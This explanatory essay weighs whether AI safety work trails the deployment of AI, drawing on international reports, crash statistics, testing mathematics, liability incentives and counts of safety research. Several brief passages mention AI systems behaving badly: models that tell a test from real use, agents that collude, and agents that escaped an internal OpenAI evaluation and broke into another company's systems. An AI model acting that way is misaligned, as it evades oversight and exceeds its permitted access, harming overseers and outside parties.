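# Whether and why AI safety work lags behind the deployment of AI in engineering, science and daily life

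## What the claim says and how widely AI is used

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that work out from data how to produce predictions, text, images, decisions or actions. Deployment means putting such a system to real use in a company, in a laboratory or with the public, rather than building or testing it. Safety work means the research, testing, engineering and oversight intended to prevent the system from causing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Many researchers, parliaments and international bodies now hold that safety work lags behind deployment, meaning that people put AI to use faster than anyone makes it safe.

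That sentence contains several comparisons, and some could be true and others false. A program that analyzes hospital scans and a chatbot on a teenager's phone pose different hazards, fall under different laws, and may have received very different amounts of safety work.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and agents

A narrow AI system does one job, such as spotting signs of eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its developers collect examples labeled with the right answers and train a model to reproduce those answers. Because the task is fixed, they can then test the model on new photographs and count how often it misses disease or raises a false alarm. Those error rates may not hold in a clinic with different cameras or patients, but the system's purpose and what counts as a mistake are still clear.

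A general-purpose model can do many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. The best-known kind is the large language model, which underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it to predict patterns in enormous quantities of text, then train it further for particular kinds of task. Users can ask the same model to draft a letter, write software or answer a question about chest pain, and no test can cover every possible request. The training also leaves a weakness. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text, and that readers often take fluency as a sign of reliability. Researchers call a model's confident falsehoods "hallucinations".

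An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human input. Typically, software gives a general-purpose model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a laboratory robot. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. An agent's mistake may take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does damage only if a person acts on it. The United Nations panel considers the methods for testing agents underdeveloped, and adds that interacting agents can fail in ways that a single agent cannot, such as miscoordination or collusion.

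In practice, one system can combine both categories. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the British engineering-safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, predicts that general-purpose models will increasingly be used in single-purpose systems. For example, a maintenance program that flags odd vibrations in a pump might gain a language model that explains the fault to the crew. Unlike the vibration detection, the language model would not be easy to test.

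### The claim in the words of those who make it

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the most cautious statement of the claim in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which general-purpose systems gain abilities quickly, but knowledge of their risks lags because evidence comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. They add that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

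*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that benchmarks (standard tests) for responsible AI are multiplying, but their growth "is not keeping up with AI advances and deployments". The evidence is that nearly all leading developers publish scores for what their models can do, but few publish scores for safety or fairness.

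In July 2026, the panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly established in 2025 made the broader claim that AI capabilities are "advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them". The United Nations (2026) went further in the accompanying press release, warning that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with capabilities. In its own summary, the panel wrote more cautiously that the gap between capabilities and effective risk management *may* lead to catastrophe.

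On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report says that the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models, are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, most of them missing legal powers or duties. Within the month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave MPs a more hedged version of the claim. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he said that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, believes but is not certain that capabilities *could* outrun the ability to oversee them.

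Of these statements, only Stanford's mentions deployment. The rest compare safety with capability, which is different. A model can become more capable before anyone outside its developer uses it, and a ten-year-old scheduling algorithm can spread to a thousand hospitals without improving. The two are connected because capable systems attract users, but evidence that models are improving quickly doesn't show that people use them unsafely. A model can also do harm before release, as happened in one of the incidents of summer 2026, when agents escaped from an internal OpenAI evaluation and broke into another company's systems.

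The statements are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. Both documents, however, drew on large and varied groups, and over 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel says its members reached broad consensus, though it does not expect each of them to endorse every point, and it says its document does not carry the UN's endorsement.

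None of these passages compares the growth rate of safety work with that of deployment. A 2023 version of the claim was based on an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI papers concern safety, but that share does not measure the rate of harm.

The MPs who make the claim also want AI to spread through the British economy, and they argue that it will not do so unless people trust it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of their reasoning, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, good protections would give small firms in particular the confidence to adopt the technology. On that view, a safety lag would slow deployment as well as make it dangerous.

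### Two meanings of safety

Engineers who build brakes or flight controls have a fairly settled definition of safety, which Fearnley and Habli (2025) give in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm to human health, property or the environment. The level of risk judged acceptable differs from industry to industry. Safety in this sense also depends on how and where a system is used, so a language model can't be called safe or unsafe until someone specifies what it will do, for whom, and with what checks. International standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety equipment, and ISO 26262, for cars, use this definition and give manufacturers definite requirements to meet.

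Researchers on advanced AI use "safety" more broadly. Many of them study properties of the model itself, such as whether it follows instructions, whether it deceives the people testing it, and whether humans could keep control of a much more capable successor. The most extreme harm they consider is human extinction. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes technical work on making systems reliable and secure, "sociotechnical" work that examines a system in the society around it, and work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The UK government defines AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, which is broad enough to cover all of this work. Engineers of critical systems would class many of the deliberate harms as security problems, and they treat security as a separate discipline.

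Fearnley and Habli call the widening scope of AI safety "concept creep", a term from psychology for the way harm-related words come to cover more over time. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children, but now also covers behaviour among adults at work. They argue that AI safety has crept outward, to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice and extinction, and downward, to milder ones such as effects on mental wellbeing. They do not call this change progress or decline. They attribute part of it to the technology, because older machines could not personalise their output to millions of users and so could not produce some of these harms. In a separate paper, *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli doubts that the field can make swift and sustained progress until people share an understanding of what safe use means.

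The definition of safety can reverse a conclusion about whether safety work lags. Working alongside factory robots can spare people dangerous physical tasks, so an engineer who counts physical injuries may record an improvement. Coldicutt and colleagues also cite studies from China, the United States and Germany that found correlations between exposure to robots and depression, substance abuse and disengagement from work, though robots may not be the cause. An analyst who includes such harms has many more problems to work on, and a smaller share of them has an established method or standard. Similarly, the safety of a narrow industrial system looks like a mostly solved kind of problem if extinction risk is left out, but once that risk is included, no existing method could be called adequate for the most advanced systems. In a 2023 passage that Coldicutt and colleagues quote, the AI Security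 Institute acknowledged that it was not yet possible to build full safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) for models significantly more advanced than those of the day.

An engineer and an AI researcher who disagree about whether safety lags may therefore agree on every fact.

### Four gaps

A shortfall in safety can arise in at least four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

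- **Research gap:** nobody knows an adequate method for making a given use safe. A traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa and gets a confident, wrong answer. Developers can make such answers rarer, but no known technique rules them out. The UN panel sees the same problem in agents, for which science offers no guarantee that they will keep to their instructions.

- **Application gap:** a method exists and those who deploy the system do not use it. An office lets an AI assistant send emails to customers unread, although one setting would make it wait for a person's approval.

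- **Disclosure gap:** the safety work may exist, but outsiders cannot see or check it. A parent wants to know how a company tested its homework helper with children and finds only a sentence about taking safety seriously. The testing may have been excellent. Governments are often in the parent's position, since, as the UN panel points out, their experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

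- **Rule gap:** no binding standard or law covers the use. A kettle on sale in Britain has to meet legal safety requirements. A frontier model does not have to pass through the AI Security Institute before release, because the institute works by voluntary cooperation.

Each gap can occur without the others. A company may test thoroughly in a field with no rules, and a hospital may ignore a check that the law requires. More research does not help the office with the email assistant, and developers cannot obey a new law that requires a technique nobody has invented.

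A gap describes one moment, while a lag implies that safety work is failing to catch up, which takes data from at least two dates to show. Some measures have improved. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and that jobs in AI governance grew by 17% in 2025. Having a policy is weak evidence that anyone follows it, but it does count against the idea that organisations are doing nothing as they adopt AI.

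### What the absence of a lag would look like

Testing whether safety work lags requires a quantity that could show either result. One candidate is the total harm that AI systems cause, *H = r × U*, where *U* is exposure, or the amount of use (miles, patients, conversations), and *r* is the harm per unit of use. By this measure, there is no lag if *H* stays level or declines as *U* grows. For example, *r* must fall by at least half if use doubles, and by at least a third if use grows by 50%.

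A hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis covers 10 million miles in a year and has 20 crashes with injuries, or 2 per million miles. The next year it covers 40 million miles. To pass the test, it can have no more than 20 such crashes, or 0.5 per million miles. If it has 30, or 0.75 per million miles, it has fallen behind even though each mile is far safer than the year before.

This standard is demanding, and one can fairly object that it leaves out what AI replaces. If human drivers with a worse record would otherwise have driven those 30 million extra miles, the roads are safer even though the taxis injured more people than the year before. Where AI replaces a riskier practice, comparing it with that practice is probably the better way to judge whether deployment does good. The test measures only whether safety is keeping up with use.

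The test works badly for rare disasters. A harm that has never happened has a recorded rate of zero at any level of exposure, which is little evidence of what will happen next year. Assessing those risks requires examining the safeguards directly. The test also requires a measure of exposure. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but without knowing how much AI was used in each year, nobody can tell whether the rate rose or fell.

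### How far AI has spread

The largest usage figures are for chatbots. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and in July the UN panel reported over a billion users of conversational AI. If the number of users grew from 700 million to a billion, harm per user would have to fall by 30% to keep total harm constant. This calculation is probably too simple, because both figures are minimums and may not count the same products. Still, use is clearly growing fast. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, while the World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring a billion people online.

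In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that the share is likely below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Safeguards also work less well in some places than others. The UN panel notes that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a rate of harm from the United States may be a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

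Weekly use, however, is a poor measure of reliance. It covers both asking a chatbot for a limerick and asking it whether to stop taking a medicine. The UN panel separates access to AI from adoption, by which it means building AI into workflows, decisions and production, and it treats adoption as the slower and costlier step. Surveys that record only whether firms use AI also fail to measure reliance, because they count a bakery whose owner drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that lets a model decide on loans. The bank matters more for safety, since harm is most likely where people act on the output without checking it.

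In health care, one kind of use easily turns into the other. Clinics use general-purpose models to speed up paperwork, a task that suits the models. Yet about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, and some of those users are in effect asking the same technology for a diagnosis. Fewer people use narrow medical systems, but they rely on them much more heavily. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The UN panel credits part of the benefit to an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment afterwards. The program's safety therefore depends partly on people and clinics that no test of the software would examine.

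Around a third of teachers reported using AI as of 2024, and only about 40% had received any training in it.

Scientists adopted AI early and used it heavily. More than 3 million researchers have used AlphaFold, a narrow system that has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins. That figure includes both researchers who looked up one structure and those who built a drug programme on several. AI may also have cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings. The most automated use is the self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The UN panel reports that agents in such chemistry laboratories have sped up the discovery of materials more than tenfold. This result measures the laboratories' capability and doesn't show how many exist.

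Figures for programming have the same limitation. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, so the half-hour figure was soon out of date. Neither figure measures the share of working software that AI now writes, or how much of it a person reads before it runs.

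In heavy industry and infrastructure, AI systems are mostly older and narrower. Operators in transport, energy, water and manufacturing use them to detect faults, predict when equipment needs maintenance and manage supply chains. Coldicutt and colleagues judge that AI in engineered systems gets significantly more scrutiny and assurance than consumer products or general office software. If they are right, that is a reason to expect the lag to vary. Their overall judgement is based on a 20-day search covering 333 sources, including news reports and social media posts, and they do not measure the difference. They also find that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can take priority over assurance, and that the growing use of general-purpose models in infrastructure is likely to create risks that current assurance methods cannot handle.

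## Reasons safety work might trail deployment, and reasons it might not

Safety work could trail deployment for statistical, financial, organisational or legal reasons. The strength of each reason varies by field, and one that sounds convincing for chatbots may hardly apply to aircraft.

### Proving safety takes more data than proving ability

A few successes are enough to show that a system can do a task, such as translating a difficult contract, at least some of the time. Showing that it almost never makes a dangerous mistake is much harder, because such a mistake may occur only once in thousands of uses.

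Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then *(1 − p)ⁿ*. A tester who has seen *n* clean trials wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

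*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05*, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly −*p*, so *np ≈ 3* and

*p ≈ 3/n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, if a system passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 100. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. Some engineering standards require far lower rates than that. The trials can rule out failure rates above the bound, at that level of confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below it, including zero.

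In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

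That is the best case, because it assumes the cars never kill anyone. If they do, a developer who wants to know their death rate to within 20% must observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to measure, because deaths would be rarer.

The mileage needed depends a good deal on the type of harm and the confidence required. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the requirement for injuries is only about 4 million miles without one. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, and at that level the mileage needed for deaths falls to about 64 million. Google's fleet had driven only 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, too few to compare injuries or deaths. Later crash records make that comparison more feasible.

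Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe a case where they did not. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and more trials on the same data would not have exposed this flaw. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

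Safety can sometimes be established without repeated trials. Kalra and Paddock point out that engineers can test a curtain airbag in a laboratory because it is fairly simple and its operating conditions are known. The statistical problem is worst for systems that take open-ended inputs and have no external safeguards to limit the damage. Much of the exposure needed to test these systems can only come from deployment, so some of the evidence has to come after use begins. Deployers can still decide how many people to expose to a system before that evidence is available.

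### New versions and old evidence

Software can run 30,000 trials in an afternoon if another program can grade the answers. If a nurse has to read each answer, even a good pace of 500 a day means 60 days of grading, and a newer version of the model may be out by then.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into a capability index. In 2026 it reported that 17 models had successively led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. In seven weeks, the tester with the nurse completes 24,500 trials. If all are clean, the bound is near 1 in 8,200, so the shortfall is small. But testing to a target of 1 in 100,000 would take 600 days, during which the lead would change about 12 times at the reported pace.

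The seven-week figure includes every gain Epoch counts, however slight, and the lead passes between rival companies. A hospital that uses one company's model therefore need not switch and start again each time a competitor edges ahead. But the release dates that Epoch lists for single developers show a similar pace. If smaller and specialised versions are left out, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in four steps between August 2025 and April 2026, an average of 65 days each, and Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 in three steps that averaged 62 days.

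How much of the earlier safety evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed and where the protection is. Suppose a hospital's drug pump has a separate circuit that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum. Evidence that the circuit works still applies with any new AI model that cannot bypass or reprogram it. If the developer only redesigns the screen, evidence about the model's answers still holds, but evidence about how nurses read them may not.

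Retraining is the difficult case because the tester needs evidence that the new model is no worse at the task. Rerunning the old trials can provide it, as long as the developer did not train the model on them. A tester who counts each old trial as half a new one can treat 30,000 old trials as 15,000 new ones and finish the rest in 30 days, but has no statistical basis for choosing one half. The deployer could also keep the tested version for as long as the supplier offers it, but would then miss the fixes in the new one. A deployer who could have kept the tested model but lets the supplier replace it automatically has an application gap rather than a research gap.

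### Who pays for the harm

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes such cars as being in public beta-testing, which put pedestrians and other drivers at risk while the company collected the data. A company that doesn't bear the full cost of its accidents has a reason to spend too little on preventing them.

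Competition can make this worse. In a made-up example, two firms compete for $10 million in profit, which they split equally if they launch together. Testing costs a firm $1 million and delays its launch, so a firm that skips testing while its rival tests takes $2 million of the rival's share. An untested product causes $6 million of expected harm. The firm that sold it pays a third of that, and the public bears the rest. One firm's earnings, in millions of dollars, are then:

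| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 4 | 2 |
| **Firm skips testing** | 5 | 3 |

Each firm earns $1 million more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and earn $3 million each, although each would have earned $4 million if both had tested, and the public suffers $8 million of harm.

Stronger liability would make testing the better choice. If the firm had to pay two-thirds of the harm, skipping tests would earn it $3 million against a rival that tests and $1 million against one that doesn't, less than testing would earn in either case. The better choice switches when the firm's share of the harm reaches one half. With no liability, racing is no longer the problem, because both firms earn more when neither tests ($5 million each) than when both do. They would have no reason to test even if they could agree not to race.

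Narayanan and Kapoor list earlier races of this kind in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation, where companies could leave others to bear the costs of poor safety and customers could not easily judge the risk. They say such races end once regulation makes companies bear those costs. Raji and Dobbe describe a smaller case from software, in which Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. Customers sued under American law, which protects video records unusually well, and Netflix cancelled a further contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled it without the legal threat, and note that worries about screen addiction, where companies face less legal risk, have had little effect on corporate decisions.

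The driverless car industry is evidence against a general race to the bottom on safety. Of the four companies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare, Waymo was the most cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to both failures. That is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which was also aggressive, was still selling cars.

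They contrast this with social media, where TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms and nobody could easily attribute a given harm to a particular feed. A car crash is easier to trace to a manufacturer than the harm done when a chatbot persuades someone to put off seeing a doctor, which can be mistaken for the normal course of the illness. On this reasoning, racing should be a bigger problem for consumer chatbots than for vehicles, even though a single vehicle failure is more violent.

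### Developers know the model and deployers know the use

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazardous software for decades. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, which includes the model, the surrounding software, the operators and the organisation that employs them, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion in an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, and their later one illustrates it with phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. The harmful part of the plan is in the software that the thief has built around the model.

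If that is right, the knowledge needed to make a general-purpose model safe is split between firms. The developer knows how it trained the model and where it tends to fail, but doesn't know that a clinic has connected the model to its appointment system. The clinic knows its patients and staff but can't inspect the model. Each may reasonably assume that the other has checked how the model and the appointment system work together.

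The division causes trouble even between partners who work closely together. Raji and Dobbe describe the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which invested $62 million over five years in a system based on IBM's Watson to advise cancer doctors. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system was trained on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. The program closed before any doctor trusted it enough to use it on real patients. The failure was expensive, but the mismatch was at least found before deployment.

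In the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's managers could review how the human operators behaved in the test cars, but American crash investigators found that they rarely did so. The operator had been looking at a phone. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the system at any moment but relied on it too heavily, and the car's method of checking his attention did not work well. Both companies had safeguards that failed in practice, and testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this.

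The whole-system argument can go too far. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that many safety measures belong in the surrounding system but argues that others make more sense in the model. This makes practical sense because thousands of small businesses that build on one model cannot each retrain it to stop inventing drug doses, whereas its developer can reduce the problem for all of them at once. Evaluating whole systems can also be difficult for regulators. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medical regulator, to evaluate AI devices together with the hospital routines around them, but regulators have not fully done so.

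### Laws that come too early or too late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI.

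Narayanan and Kapoor argue, according to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, that laws written now to prevent catastrophes from far more advanced AI would aim at the wrong targets. But they also give an example of safety trailing deployment. For the first decades of the motor car, hardly anyone thought safety was the manufacturer's job. Financial regulators moved faster, though still after the event, when they introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading following the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part.

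Political obstacles, as well as ignorance, can delay safety work. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) lists several measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, including transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States on any of them. They blame a legislative process with too many points at which someone can block a bill, a problem that more knowledge about AI would not fix.

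The dilemma is much weaker where a general law already covers a use of AI. Aviation regulators did not need to foresee AI, because they held it to their existing safety standards. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing law covers most high-risk sectors in this way, and that critics who see no regulation are looking only for laws about models. American state legislatures also considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens. The number of bills is weak evidence that people are protected, but it is evidence against the idea that lawmakers always wait. For new uses, Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* supports a similar approach, on the grounds that nobody can predict AI's effects well enough to prevent all harm in advance.

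### The case that deployment is the slow part

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument is that deployment is what lags in the uses that matter most for safety. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products, and find a speed limit at each stage. For an earlier study, they listed about 50 applications in which institutions base decisions on predictions of how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a few hand-picked inputs. None used transformers, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. A major reason, they argue, is that testing can't show how a complicated, opaque model will behave in every setting, so institutions stay with simple models for serious decisions.

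Safety risks also slowed the development of driverless cars. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned to beat the best human chess players within hours by playing against itself. Cars improved through a similar process of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because each round put people at risk and developers could expand only gradually. Generative AI, meanwhile, was used less intensively than headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and surely too low now.

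The argument counters each of the mechanisms above. If organisations demand reliability before they hand over a dangerous task, exposure grows slowly where a failure would do most harm, and testers have time to collect their 30,000 trials. The release of a new model every two months has little effect on an institution that still uses regression. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so a model that badly misread instructions would fail early, while the stakes were low. They suggest checking all this by tracking how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. In 2025 they knew of no case of rapid adoption for such tasks, even where no regulation applied.

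Their sepsis example is a problem for their argument. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had put Epic's tool into use since 2017. The tool did not require FDA review, and no formal system monitored it across sites. Sepsis kills, so this was a consequential task, yet hospitals adopted the tool before a study exposed its poor performance. Either there was no demand for reliability, or the developer's own figures were enough to satisfy it.

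Other evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. City Journal, an American policy magazine, writes that hospitals are taking up AI "at a dizzying rate" and that the number of FDA-approved applications has grown from about 40 to over 1,200 in ten years. But approvals don't measure use, and each one means that a regulator reviewed the product first, as Narayanan and Kapoor say happens. A newsletter article, *The Deployment Has Already Happened*, cites industry data from January 2026 in which two-thirds of hospitals with Epic's software use "ambient" AI tools, such as programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. If the figure is correct, hospitals can adopt AI very quickly. Drafting notes is less dangerous than diagnosing sepsis, but an error in a patient's record can still hurt someone later.

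Slow adoption also has causes other than caution. The preprint *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* re-examines 12 published deployments of clinical AI and attributes failures to decisions that hospitals had left vague, such as who must act on an alert and who is responsible for the result. In such hospitals, doctors acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them. Adoption there is slow in one sense, but safety checks did not cause the delay, and it led to no extra testing.

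Some critics agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI spreads slowly in dangerous work but reject what they conclude from it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the point about safety-critical sectors but argues that "normal" understates AI, which may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That disagreement is about the eventual size of the change and has little bearing on whether hospitals are careful today. The journalist Derek Thompson raises a more relevant objection. He agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly but fears that it will quickly become dangerous in cyberattacks and biology. In their 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They would rather improve the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, than restrict the models. They also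 admit that governments have done too little of this.

Slow adoption by institutions does not protect against misuse or against agents that escape from a developer's tests, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. It also does little to protect someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home, since no hospital committee has approved that use and the model may have been released only two weeks earlier.

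### Whether safety work pays for itself

Another argument against a lag is that safety work makes products usable, so companies have a commercial reason to do it. Training a model to follow instructions and avoid abusive answers is safety work, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it instrumental in getting language models to market. They expect market forces to do much to keep people in control of AI, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. In the example with two firms, skipping the tests was worth $1 million to a firm whatever its rival did. If buyers would pay a firm more than $1 million extra for a tested product, both firms would test without any change in the law.

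But buyers have to be able to tell the difference, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that consumers find product safety hard to judge. Some safety measures also make a product worse for the buyer. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe that guardrails added after training often make a system less flexible and usable. A filter strict enough to stop phishing emails will probably also block some honest marketing. The marketer notices the refusal, but the people protected from phishing don't know that the filter helped them.

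Commercial motives should therefore lead to plenty of work on faults that customers notice, such as invented facts and broken code, and less on harm to people who are not customers. They should also lead to too little work on very rare failures, even those that would hurt customers. Most buyers will never encounter such a failure, and a seller would need tens of thousands of trials without one to prove that its product was better.

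## Counts of safety research and spending

If companies concentrate on faults that customers notice, published research should show the same pattern. Several groups have counted safety papers, and others have estimated the money and staff behind them. Safety's share of AI research ranges from about 2% to more than 8% across the counts, mostly because the groups define safety differently and search different sources.

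### How analysts count safety papers

Analysts use software to sort AI articles, usually by title and abstract, because two million articles are too many to read. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has made the broadest count. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand as safety research or not, then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, to label far more. ETO kept only rules whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time. It used these rough labels to train a program called a classifier to recognise safety research, then ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database.

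Because safety papers are rare, small classification errors can distort their count. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 AI articles concern safety. A classifier that finds 18 of them but also flags 1% of the other 980 will count about 28, which is 40% too many. These error rates are hypothetical, but ETO warns that its classifier produces false positives and that its totals are estimates.

The definition of safety research probably matters more. ETO deliberately uses a broad one, counting research meant to make AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness (reliable performance on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, bias, monitoring, and alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), but leaves out most work on privacy and public policy. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes a much narrower approach,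 in which a classifier separates alignment papers from all other AI research.

### Why the shares differ

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. The yearly number grew by 312%, roughly quadrupling. The 2% appears to cover all six years together, so it does not show that safety's share stayed flat, though the figures are often read that way. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. If it kept to about that pace, safety's share of each year's articles was rising and may nearly have doubled.

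An update in August 2026 changed the period covered to 2019–2024. The AI safety page of ETO's online Research Almanac lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts articles on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10% of AI research. That implies around 2 million AI articles overall, of which safety makes up a little under 3%.

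The figures of 2% and almost 3% come from different editions, so the difference between them does not measure a year's progress. In the earlier edition, American authors contributed to 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newer edition includes fewer articles by American authors, although American safety research grew by 66% over the period it covers. The most likely explanation is that ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations between editions. Comparisons within one edition are safer. Articles on large language models grew by 886% from 2019 to 2024, though from a very low base, and safety research grew more slowly than that in nine of the ten countries that publish most on safety.

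A separate count from 2026 shows a much steeper rise. A group of analysts had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers. There were 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers), 101 in 2023 (1.5%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

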